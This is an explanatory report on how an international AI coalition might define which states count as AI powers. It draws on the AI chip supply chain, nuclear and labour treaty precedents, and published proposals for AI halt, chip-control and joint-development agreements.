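# Which states count as AI powers: defining the founding members of an international AI coalition

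## What a founding coalition is and what AI power consists of

A founding coalition is the group of states that negotiate and first join an international agreement or agency, and so write its rules. Many proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) begin with a few leading states agreeing on limits, inspections or joint research, with others joining later. An "AI power" is a state that meets whatever test the founders set for leading status. Governments and researchers have not agreed on a test. The usual tests are based on companies, chips, or the machines and factories used to make chips, and they identify different states.

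Writers on the subject have given more thought to what a new AI body would do than to who would start it. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals and sorts them by function into seven models, from scientific panels to agencies that would enforce restrictions. Its introduction lists open design questions about mandate, centralisation, formality, voting rules and later revision, but not about who the founders should be. According to the review, small clubs such as the G7 can often set policy faster than wider bodies because their members already largely agree. However, a club of like-minded states can easily leave out the state whose conduct matters most.

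### Founding and joining later

Under the United Nations Charter, the original members are the states that signed and ratified the Charter after either attending the San Francisco conference of 1945 or signing the wartime Declaration by United Nations of 1942. Nobody examined their fitness, but a later applicant has to be "peace-loving" and, in the organisation's judgment, able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations. The United Nations says admission also requires nine of the fifteen votes in the Security Council, with none of the five permanent members voting against.

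Those five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) gained far more from the founding than the other original members. The Charter could not enter into force until all five had ratified it. Each can veto any non-procedural Security Council decision. Charter amendments also require ratification by all five, so none can lose its seat by amendment without its consent. Article 23 still lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although the governments in Beijing and Moscow now hold those seats. The other founders each received a General Assembly vote, as did states that joined later. Since founding status did not by itself confer leading status, an AI agreement would need a separate rule for each.

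The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a Beijing-based lender that China proposed and that opened in 2016, weights its members' votes instead of naming permanent seats. States that signed or later endorsed a memorandum of October 2014 sent representatives to the meetings that prepared the bank's founding, and so took part in drafting its articles. The negotiators' *Report on the Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* calls these states the prospective founding members. The final articles, reproduced on the legal website Qanoon.om, define a founding member as a state on an attached list that signed and completed the formalities by fixed dates.

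Founding status gave members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank little extra voting power. Each founding member holds 600 extra votes. *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* (Lichtenstein 2018), written by the bank's first general counsel, reports that under the original allocations these votes together made up only about 3 percent of the total, while about 85 percent followed shareholding. China, the largest shareholder, held 26.06 percent of the votes at the signing, according to AJOT's *China to hold some veto powers in new Asian bank*. Because the most important decisions need 75 percent, China could block a change to the articles or the election of a president. It could not keep out a new member by itself, because admission needs only a majority of governors who together hold a majority of the votes.

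Advantages of this kind can outlast the facts that justified them. Lichtenstein notes that the United States held 35 percent of the votes at the World Bank's main lending arm in 1947 and now holds just over 15 percent. In 1989 the members agreed to let the American share fall below 20 percent and, as part of the same deal, raised the majority needed to amend the charter from 80 to 85 percent, which preserved the American veto. If founders test for AI power only once, the result could fix privileges for decades, even though the ranking of states in AI may shift much sooner.

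### How a frontier model comes to exist

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the highest current level of capability, and a frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains such models. No country carries out every step of the work at the leading edge.

The chain starts with a chip design. Developers train their models on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors, which perform many calculations in parallel. The leading designer is Nvidia, an American company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, attributes more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia's chips, much of the remainder to Google and Amazon, and a small but growing share to China's Huawei. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a strategy of contracting out every phase of manufacturing, most of it in Asia.

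Making a chip means printing circuits on a disc of silicon, known as a wafer. A lithography machine projects light through or from a patterned mask, shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The factory then develops the coating, etches away the excess material and repeats the cycle for each further layer. The whole process can take up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch machine-maker's annual report for 2025. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

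k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ stands for refinements in the process. Shorter wavelengths therefore print finer circuits. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the best machines of the older, deep-ultraviolet kind, and chipmakers need it for the most intricate layers of the most advanced chips. A factory with only the older machines can approach the same fineness by exposing a layer several times, at the price of more masks and more steps.

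ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. Each one contains more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), which takes the late 2030s as its starting estimate for commercial-scale Chinese production. China has since announced a breakthrough, but in October it was still far behind ASML (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

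The machines go to foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest, and Stanford HAI finds that it makes almost every leading AI chip. Some of that work has begun to move to the United States, where a TSMC expansion started operating in 2025. Samsung of South Korea also produces wafers for Nvidia.

A processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. AI processors therefore sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed close enough to move large volumes of data in and out quickly. Only a few firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Packaging joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Nvidia uses TSMC's CoWoS packaging technique, and prominent independent packaging firms include ASE Group of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai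 and Wistron of Taiwan then assemble and test the finished products.

The next component is the data centre, a building full of such equipment with the power supply, cooling and network to run it. The largest operators, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American. Nvidia describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs working together as "a single giant computer". Chips account for only part of the electricity load, so Stanford HAI multiplies their power rating by about 2.5 to estimate how much power AI data centres need. States that make no chips can therefore enter the AI business by providing electricity and land.

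The total processing capacity of these chips is called compute. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, where a chip with twice the performance of a single Nvidia H100 counts as two. Stanford HAI estimates that the world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after growth of roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. The estimate is based on company revenues, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. It measures how much capacity chip designers have sold, but a membership rule would need figures on where the chips are now.

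Finally, in a training run, the developer feeds the model text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) in runs that can last more than 100 days. The main developers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Many developers rent computing capacity from cloud companies, so a developer and the chips it uses may be in different countries. The resulting model is a set of numbers stored in computer files, which are far easier to copy or send abroad than anything earlier in the chain.

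### Building, blocking and paying

A state can matter to this chain in several ways. The power to build is the ability to turn chips, electricity and skilled staff into a frontier model. The power to block is the ability to deny others something they cannot get elsewhere. The power to pay is the ability to fund chips and data centres on a large scale, whether or not anyone in the country can design a chip or train a leading model.

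The Netherlands can block others without much capacity to build AI itself. Its power comes from ASML, which occupies a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that a state controlling one can block others. A company's monopoly becomes a state's power only through law, usually through export licences, and the United States has gone furthest in using them. Nvidia describes the sequence in its annual report. In August 2022 the American government announced licence requirements for exports of certain advanced chips to China. By October 2023 the rules also covered Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, and companies elsewhere whose parent had its headquarters in China. In April 2025 the government extended them to the H20, a less powerful chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that exceeded demand. By August officials were licensing some H20 sales to China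 again. The United States can therefore block as well as build, and it can tighten or relax its restrictions within months.

Blocking mainly affects future supply. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past thirty years are still in use. A ban on new sales would not stop them from running, though they would run less well if ASML also withdrew parts and maintenance. Chips already in data centres would also keep running. A coalition of only chokepoint states could therefore slow the growth of compute everywhere, but it would have little leverage over a developer that already had enough chips for its next training run.

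Money can help secure supply, and Nvidia itself sometimes places orders it cannot cancel, pays premiums or puts down deposits to do so. But money cannot buy a licence that a government refuses to grant, which is why wealthy Gulf states have had to negotiate with Washington for chips they could easily afford. Spending power is also hard to measure. Private investment in AI in the United States was 23 times China's in 2025, but *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) warns that the comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because much of it passes through state investment funds. Investment also crosses borders without transferring the other kinds of power. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI in 2025 and holds about 11 percent of the company, but Mistral is still French and ASML's EUV machines are still Dutch.

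A membership rule based on one of these powers can easily miss states that hold the others. Suppose the founders are the states with frontier developers, and they agree to limit the size of training runs. A rich state outside the agreement could still order chips, hire researchers and train a large model at home, unless the states that supply the chips had also signed. If only the suppliers were founders, the agreement would not bind today's developers. A rule based on how many chips a state has within its borders would include states that have paid for large data centres, but also some that only host machines for foreign companies, and it would leave out a country whose one factory every chipmaker depends on.

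Under a developer test, a state is an AI power if it hosts a frontier developer. Under a compute test, it qualifies if the AI chips it holds total more than a set number of H100-equivalents. Under a chokepoint test, it qualifies if it controls a step in chip production that nobody else can supply. None of these candidate tests directly measures a state's ability to pay. The compute test comes closest, but it reflects a state's money only after the state has found a seller, obtained any licence it needs and switched the machines on.

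## How earlier treaties defined their leading states

Earlier agreements defined their leading states in three ways. A measured threshold uses a number or a fact that can be dated, so anyone with the evidence can work out who qualifies. A named list gives the qualifying states in the text. An open standard uses general words, such as "most advanced", which an institution must then apply. Nuclear diplomacy has produced an example of each. The fullest argument over an open standard took place at the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments disputed for three years which states were "of chief industrial importance".

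### The date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 puts its members in two groups. Nuclear-weapon states must not help others get nuclear weapons. All other members give up the right to have them and accept inspections. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that has "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device "prior to 1 January 1967" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

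Five states met the definition: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Geneva disarmament talks submitted their draft Non-Proliferation Treaty on 24 August 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The cut-off date had passed almost eight months earlier, so no government could qualify by rushing through a nuclear test.

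The rule needed no committee to apply it, because governments can detect a nuclear explosion in another country. Nobody has seriously disputed which states had carried one out by the end of 1966. But the rule counted only states that had exploded a device, and a state can have the capability without doing so. South Africa later built six nuclear weapons, never exploded one, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

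India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, more than seven years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967. The treaty therefore counts India as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever the size of its arsenal, and India could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of the members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any of the five could block it.

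India and France were among the 21 states that abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, according to the record that the International Atomic Energy Agency printed with the treaty. France and China both met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state but did not join until 1992. When the treaty took effect in 1970, only three of the five states that met the definition were members.

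### The 44 names in the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Several governments would not accept a ban that took effect without the states most able to break it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the states required for the treaty to take effect had to include the five nuclear-weapon states and three "threshold" states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: India, Israel and Pakistan.

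The negotiators looked for neutral criteria that would include these eight states, rather than listing them alone. According to FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, a commentary on the text, a state had to meet three conditions. First, it had to belong to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996. The Conference had decided to admit new members, including Israel, only the day before. Second, the state had to appear in an IAEA table of countries with nuclear power reactors or in a similar table for research reactors. Third, it had to have formally taken part in the Conference's 1996 session. India met this last condition. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) mentions a working paper on the preamble that India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, submitted in January 1996.

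Annex 2 of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 44 states that had nuclear reactors. Reactors were a rough stand-in for the ability to make bomb material, so the list includes Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire as well as Russia and the United States. The annex names each state, so the list does not change when a country builds its first reactor or closes its last one.

All 44 must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Any one of them can therefore block it by not ratifying. India, which had already refused to sign, objected to making its ratification a condition and stopped the Conference from adopting the text. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. According to the OECD NEA's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 178 states have ratified,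 including 35 of the 44. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, and the treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption.

A shorter list of required states would not have brought the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force. Of the eight states that the negotiators most needed, only France and the United Kingdom are among the 35 required states that have ratified it. The other six would have been enough to block the treaty, even without the three holdouts that the longer list added (Egypt, Iran and North Korea).

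### "Most advanced" at the IAEA and "chief importance" at ICAO

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Article VI of its Statute reserves seats on the Board of Governors, which runs the agency, for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials" (chiefly uranium and thorium). The Statute sets no numerical threshold for "most advanced". The outgoing Board decides who qualifies, so the states already in the leading group choose its next members. Thirteen of the 35 seats now go to members the Board designates this way, according to the encyclopedia entry *The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*.

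The original Statute, reproduced in the British foreign ministry's treaty series (FCDO 1958), had a more elaborate scheme. A preparatory commission picked the first five "most advanced" members: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It then added the most advanced member in each region that these five did not represent, which brought in Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa. Two more seats went to other producers of source materials. For these, the drafters named four candidates, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and barred a state that held one of the seats from holding it again the following year. One more seat went to a supplier of technical assistance, and the agency's General Conference elected ten other members.

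These producer seats are the closest precedent for giving chip suppliers a place in an AI coalition. Belgium had no nuclear weapons, but it controlled the uranium of the Congo, and the founders treated supply as a claim to a seat separate from skill in building reactors or bombs. Supply was still a weaker claim than technical skill. The most advanced states could expect to return to the Board every year, while the four named producers had to take turns, and an amendment that took effect in 1973 abolished their category. The Netherlands could reasonably ask for more than Belgium got, because uranium had many possible sources, while the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines is Dutch.

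Because the Board applies the standard itself, it can also consider factors that have little to do with technology. In 1977 it designated Egypt in place of South Africa as the most advanced member in Africa. South Africa was by then a major uranium producer with its own enrichment technology, but most governments no longer wanted it on the Board because of apartheid.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lets all its members decide which states lead in air transport. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, its Assembly elects a Council every three years and must give adequate representation to the states of "chief importance in air transport", to other states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to regions that would otherwise have no seat. Members vote without a binding formula. In 2022, months after invading Ukraine, Russia failed to win re-election to the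 first group, although it still had the largest airspace in the world.

### The dispute over "chief industrial importance"

The International Labour Organization (ILO), created in 1919 alongside the League of Nations, negotiates labour standards among governments, employers and workers. Its founding rules were part of the Treaty of Versailles. Article 393 gave governments twelve of the 24 places on the Governing Body, eight of them to the members "of the chief industrial importance". The text, as annotated in the US State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, does not define the phrase, but the Council of the League decided any question about which members qualified.

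The wording was a compromise. Britain had first proposed permanent seats for the five main victors of the war. Emile Vandervelde of Belgium and other delegates from smaller states replied that any privilege should be based on the organisation's work, not military strength. A German law-journal article, *Die acht Staaten von größter wirtschaftlicher Bedeutung im Verwaltungsrat der Internationalen Arbeitsorganisation* (1935), records that the British delegation then proposed the wording about industry.

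A committee in London had to apply the formula and name eight countries before the first conference met in Washington in October 1919. According to the US State Department's *Annex*, the committee's members came from Belgium, France, Italy, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The committee's list consisted of those seven countries and Germany.

The committee adopted seven criteria, which the historian Gidney, in *The Development Dichotomy*, sets out with the later scores. Four measured size: industrial population, horsepower used in industry, length of railways and merchant shipping. Three were ratios: industrial workers to total population, horsepower per head, and railway length to land area. On each measure the leading state got 100 points and the others a proportionate number. The total was

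2 × (industrial population + horsepower + shipping) + railways + the three ratios

For India this came to 2 × (61.5 + 10.7 + 1.0) + 92.3 + 13.75, or about 252. Switzerland scored 2 × (7.6 + 6.6 + 0.4) + 7.9 + 176.4, or about 214. The ILO published these figures in 1921. They exclude the United States, which had not joined. The ranks on size and on ratios below come from adding the points in Gidney's table without the double weighting.

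| State | Rank on size, of 18 | Rank on ratios, of 18 | Total score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | 2 | 854.5 | 1 |
| Canada | 5 | 7 | 291.1 | 4 |
| Belgium | 14 | 1 | 274.4 | 6 |
| India | 4 | 17 | 252.5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 17 | 3 | 213.5 | 9 |
| Denmark | 18 | 11 | 119.0 | 14 |

The German article of 1935 says the original eight were chosen using the criteria. The letters Gidney found in the archives give a different account, and they are better evidence because they record what committee members said when India pressed them. Malcolm Delevingne, the British member, admitted that there had been little time to collect statistics and that the committee had chosen states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". It had picked Switzerland for its history in labour regulation and Japan partly as "one of the Great powers".

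India was then a British colony with its own membership, and the British minister responsible for it, Edwin Montagu, protested in October 1919. He argued that the seats should go to the countries with the most workers under the ILO's rules, which would mean counting the farm labourers and artisans the committee had left out. China supported the complaint, and India, China, Persia and Siam refused to vote in the election for the four remaining government seats. William Gemmill, the South African employers' delegate, objected that Europeans held 20 of the 24 places, as the Taranaki Herald's *International Labour* (1919) reported. Twenty Latin American states also disapproved.

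Some of the resistance to India was unrelated to industry. The American representative opposed seats for India and Canada because the British Empire already had six votes in the organisation. Britain backed India largely because a seat would add to the Empire's influence. When the United States did not join, the Governing Body lent the American seat to Denmark, partly to include a northern European country, although several other states had stronger industrial claims.

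India took its case to the League Council in January 1920. The Council declined to change the Governing Body in the middle of its term and ordered a study of the criteria before the next term began in 1922. Corrado Gini, an Italian statistician on the study committee, proposed measuring workers in need of protection, migrants, net production and foreign trade, each as both a total and a ratio. The committee thought this the most scientific method, but too few governments could supply the figures. In May 1922 it recommended keeping the 1919 criteria for the time being.

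The method of scoring was still undecided. With index points, India came eighth and displaced Switzerland. If the committee instead ranked the states on each measure and added up the ranks, India fell to eleventh, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands. India did worse under this method because its case rested on a few very large numbers, and a ranking ignores the size of a lead.

The definition of an industrial worker mattered as much. India claimed 20 million industrial workers, but the committee allowed 8 million. After the Permanent Court of International Justice advised in August 1922 that the ILO's remit covered agriculture, India raised its claim to 12 million industrial workers and 25.8 million farm workers. Its delegates also mocked the ratios by describing a state small enough for a garden, whose industrial population would fit on one chair and whole population on two,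 and which would rank fourth in the world.

Other governments objected to the criteria that put them at a disadvantage. Poland, which had a short coastline, wanted shipping excluded and submitted new statistics that ranked it eighth. Switzerland argued that relative development mattered more than total output. According to the New Zealand Herald's *The League of Nations* (1922), France supported Poland and worried about a bloc of British votes. Arthur Balfour, for Britain, insisted that the question was industrial and in no sense political. The French representative finally conceded that the man in the street would call India a greater industrial state than Sweden.

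On 30 September 1922 the Council named Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India and the United Kingdom, the top eight states by index points. But its report acknowledged that political considerations had also counted, and an argument about reputation settled India's place. The Council's authority was also in doubt. Albert Thomas, the director of the ILO, read the French text of Article 393 as allowing the Council only to advise, while Eric Drummond, the League's Secretary-General, maintained that it could decide.

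### When the ranking changes

A few weeks later an ILO committee tried to end the disputes with a named list. It proposed permanent seats for the six states whose rank nobody contested: France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and Canada would have lost the places they had just won, and the conference voted 62 to 8 to keep eight seats under the old formula. The list would have been out of date by the end of 1939. By then Germany, Japan and Italy had all left the organisation, according to the US State Department's membership table. Because the formula named no states, others could take over their seats, and by the mid-1940s China and the Netherlands were among the eight.

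The same flexibility lets incumbents protect themselves. When the United States and the Soviet Union joined the ILO in 1934, two of the eight leading states had to give up their seats. Under the 1922 criteria, those two would have been India and Italy. Officials thought it politically impossible to remove Italy, a great power, and Britain would have lost a vote if India were removed. According to the German article of 1935, the ILO's staff therefore drew up four new criteria, under which Belgium fell to thirteenth place and lost its seat, as did Canada. The Governing Body approved the new list by 24 votes to one, with Canada against.

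An open standard stays current only if someone reviews which states meet it. The ILO now has ten states of chief industrial importance and has based the choice on gross domestic product since 1983. In spring 2026 its Governing Body decided to make a new determination and scheduled it for November, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). It had put the question on that meeting's agenda a year earlier. The IAEA makes its designations every year and ICAO holds its elections every three years, without first voting on whether to do so.

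A measured threshold avoids these quarrels at the founding, but how well it works later depends on its form. A fixed date excludes every state that arrives later, as it did India. A fixed quantity can admit too many states in a fast-growing field. Suppose an AI treaty had set the bar at one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which was nearly 6 percent of the world total of about 17.1 million. If growth continued at 3.3 times a year, the same quantity would be less than 0.2 percent of the total three years later, and the leading class could fill up with minor holders. A threshold set as a share of the world total would stay useful for longer, but it would require regular, comparable figures from every large holder. The ILO could not get such figures from some of its members even for shipping and horsepower, and the table of 1921 lacked Poland's shipping and Brazil's horsepower.

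The NPT's definition would also be difficult to copy for AI because it relied on a nuclear explosion, which instruments abroad could detect. A training run happens inside a data centre and produces a computer file, so applying a rule based on having trained a model of a certain capability would require disclosure or inspection.

A named list needs no data and lets each government know its position before it signs. These are considerable advantages for a small coalition that has to act quickly. The danger comes from the powers that drafters give the listed states. The test-ban treaty's list would have done little harm if the treaty could have taken effect once most of the 44 listed states had ratified it. But the treaty required all 44 to ratify, so a listed government that lost interest in the ban could still keep it from taking effect.

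A treaty that describes its leading states in general words can admit a new kind of leader without an amendment, if the drafters choose words that cover suppliers. The IAEA's phrase expressly includes the production of source materials. If a clause reserved seats for the states "most advanced in artificial intelligence", the Netherlands would have to argue that lithography counts, much as India had to argue at the ILO that farm work did. India's argument became stronger after the court ruled on what the ILO was meant to regulate.

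## How the coalition's purpose decides which states it needs

The founders of an AI coalition have to decide its purpose before they can say which states it needs. A necessary participant is a state whose refusal to join would defeat that purpose. If the purpose is to stop a certain kind of training, a state whose companies could continue that training is a necessary participant, unless the members can stop those companies from outside. If the purpose is to control the sale of AI chips, the necessary participants are the states that could keep selling them.

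Some states can defeat an agreement's purpose by staying out, which is the argument for building a coalition around them. The other members need these states' consent most, so these states have the strongest claim to help write the rules.

The journalist Moisés Naím made a similar case in 2009 for what he called minilateralism. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the term in 1992. Naím advised governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and instead gather the few that could make the largest difference to a given problem. One example, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), was the G20, whose members accounted for about 85 percent of international trade. A trade deal among them would bring much of the benefit of a worldwide deal, because each tariff they cut helps on its own. But an AI ban that covered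 85 percent of the world's compute might achieve very little if a developer using the other 15 percent finished the forbidden model.

### Testing the argument

The states already at the talks choose the coalition's purpose. Many AI groupings consist of like-minded states, but *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes China's proposal for a body with the widest possible membership, aimed at development and access to AI. Few states could defeat that purpose by staying away, and a group of leading developers would probably not have chosen it. Being necessary to a halt in AI development gives a state no special right to decide that a halt should be the aim.

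Identifying the states that can defeat an agreement is also harder than it looks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, has listed ways that outsiders could undermine such a halt. A single reckless project in a non-member state could cancel out the restraint of all the members. Outsiders could also host research that members had banned, attract members' researchers, or find better algorithms that reduced the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. By that reckoning, almost any state might be a necessary participant.

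MIRI nevertheless argues that a halt could work without worldwide membership. Most states lack the chips for frontier training, and a coalition that controlled chip production could keep it that way. MIRI considers the states that already hold very large numbers of advanced chips vital, and it also names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key because of their place in the supply chain. If states outside the coalition continue anyway, MIRI proposes sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizing or disabling hardware. The number of states that must join therefore depends partly on how much coercion the members will accept, because a coalition prepared to sabotage foreign data centres needs fewer states to consent.

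Whether a state is necessary can also depend on who else has joined. Suppose two states make the same component, and either could supply the whole market. A project to buy the component needs only one of them, but an embargo needs both, because either could break it alone. High-bandwidth memory comes close to this case, since South Korean and American firms both make it. EUV machines come only from the Netherlands, so either plan would need Dutch cooperation.

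Even a state that everyone needs does not have to be a founder, because it could sign after others had finished the drafting and before the agreement took effect. The practical reason to bring it in earlier is that it might reject rules it had no part in writing, and the drafters would have to start again. But every extra founder is another government that can hold up the draft, as India did in the test-ban negotiations. A state's power to spoil an agreement gives other governments a reason to include it, but does not make its privileges fair.

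States with no power over AI will still feel its effects. Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013) describes a similar problem in climate talks. Supporters of minilateralism would leave out the Maldives, a low-lying island country threatened by rising seas, because it has little geopolitical weight. Critics call that unjust, while supporters reply that an undemocratic climate deal is better than none. Developing countries have made the critics' argument about digital technology too. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in 2023 the G77, their main group at the United Nations, joined China in demanding "full and equal participation of all States" in talks on a global digital agreement.

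The supporters' reply works better for some agreements than for others. The Maldives would benefit from lower emissions even if it had no part in the talks. If advanced AI is as dangerous as MIRI believes, a halt would protect outsiders in the same way. But if a few countries built a very powerful AI system together and kept most of the returns, outsiders could end up worse off than with no deal. The founders could not then justify excluding them by pointing to the benefits of an agreement.

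*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives equity as one reason to involve more states, but suggests that the strongest may be that rules covering only a few countries will fail, because bad actors can move or hide their location. By that reasoning, the coalition also needs some weaker states, because a developer might relocate to them. AI affects every country, so being affected cannot be the criterion for a small founding group, though it can justify a wider forum alongside that group or a guaranteed share of the benefits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) suggests a two-track forum with regularly reviewed criteria for the smaller track, though it concedes that deciding which countries are "AI-leading" is not straightforward.

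### Designs that restrict AI

The strictest published design comes from MIRI's own researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Several models released by 2025 had already passed that limit. Members would also have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility.

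An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. Both would have to agree to any active decision by the council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Training runs above 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the ban's limit, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Other members would have no vote on the council, although it could invite some of them to its discussions.

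Scher and colleagues chose the United States and China because most frontier development takes place there and neither state can stop it alone. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up. They expect the two governments to have enough influence to bring in nearly all other states. They also want few parties to hold a veto, so that members can change the rules quickly as the technology changes.

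In this design, the two leading members do not have to share political values. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares them to enemies who became wartime allies, such as the Chinese Communists and Nationalists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate against a common danger, but it is weaker evidence that they would cooperate against superintelligence, because those allies faced an invading army. The essay acknowledges that readers may find the threat from superintelligence less clear.

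Scher and colleagues expect that the council may add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but they leave the choice of states to negotiation. The standard is open to interpretation, and the Netherlands would be an obvious candidate. If admitting a member counts as an active decision, the United States and China would both have to consent, so either could block a state it saw as the other's ally. The draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does under the nuclear treaty.

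An agreement about chips can start with a different group of states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the export rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with a new international AI agency's safeguards. They would also have to follow those safeguards themselves and track their own chips.

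Belfield concludes that the agreement needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because the chokepoints lie in those states. Members could refuse to sell without the buyer's consent. They would not control chips already sold, but Belfield expects those chips to become outdated within a few years, so a developer at the frontier would have to keep buying. The members would exercise their power through export decisions, which they could reverse when a buyer complied.

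The list of five would have to change if another state learned to produce such chips on its own. Belfield thought in 2024 that this was years or even decades away. He also expected complaints that the agreement would divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those not, as the nuclear treaty did. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent limits on their chip purchases.

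China's role in Belfield's scheme depends on the institution. Belfield sees an advantage in including every main state with frontier development in the agency that sets and monitors safeguards, because then nobody could gain by ignoring the rules. But Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, given the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and fears of espionage. The chip agreement could begin without China, which could regain access to advanced chips by meeting the safeguards.

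### Designs that build AI

A coalition that wants to build advanced AI needs money, chips and secrecy, and its members must agree on who controls the result. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out one plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Members would invest in a single project and stop frontier training outside it. A temporary monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, and shared control would keep any one country from commanding the resulting systems.

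The plan has nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They already have arrangements for handling one another's secrets. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because chip production depends on them, which gives them what Forethought calls "hard power" over AI development. The plan leaves out Taiwan because doing so might make China more willing to join. MacAskill presumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder, but would encourage it to join later.

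Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 percent and the eight other founders 15 percent between them. The plan reserves another 10 percent for all countries in good standing, which includes non-members that have agreed to stop training frontier models. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

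The requirement for the founders' agreement could be the only real check on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those non-voting shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. Under the founders rule, it would still need the agreement of five of the other eight founders. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out that rule and mentions only the two-thirds vote.

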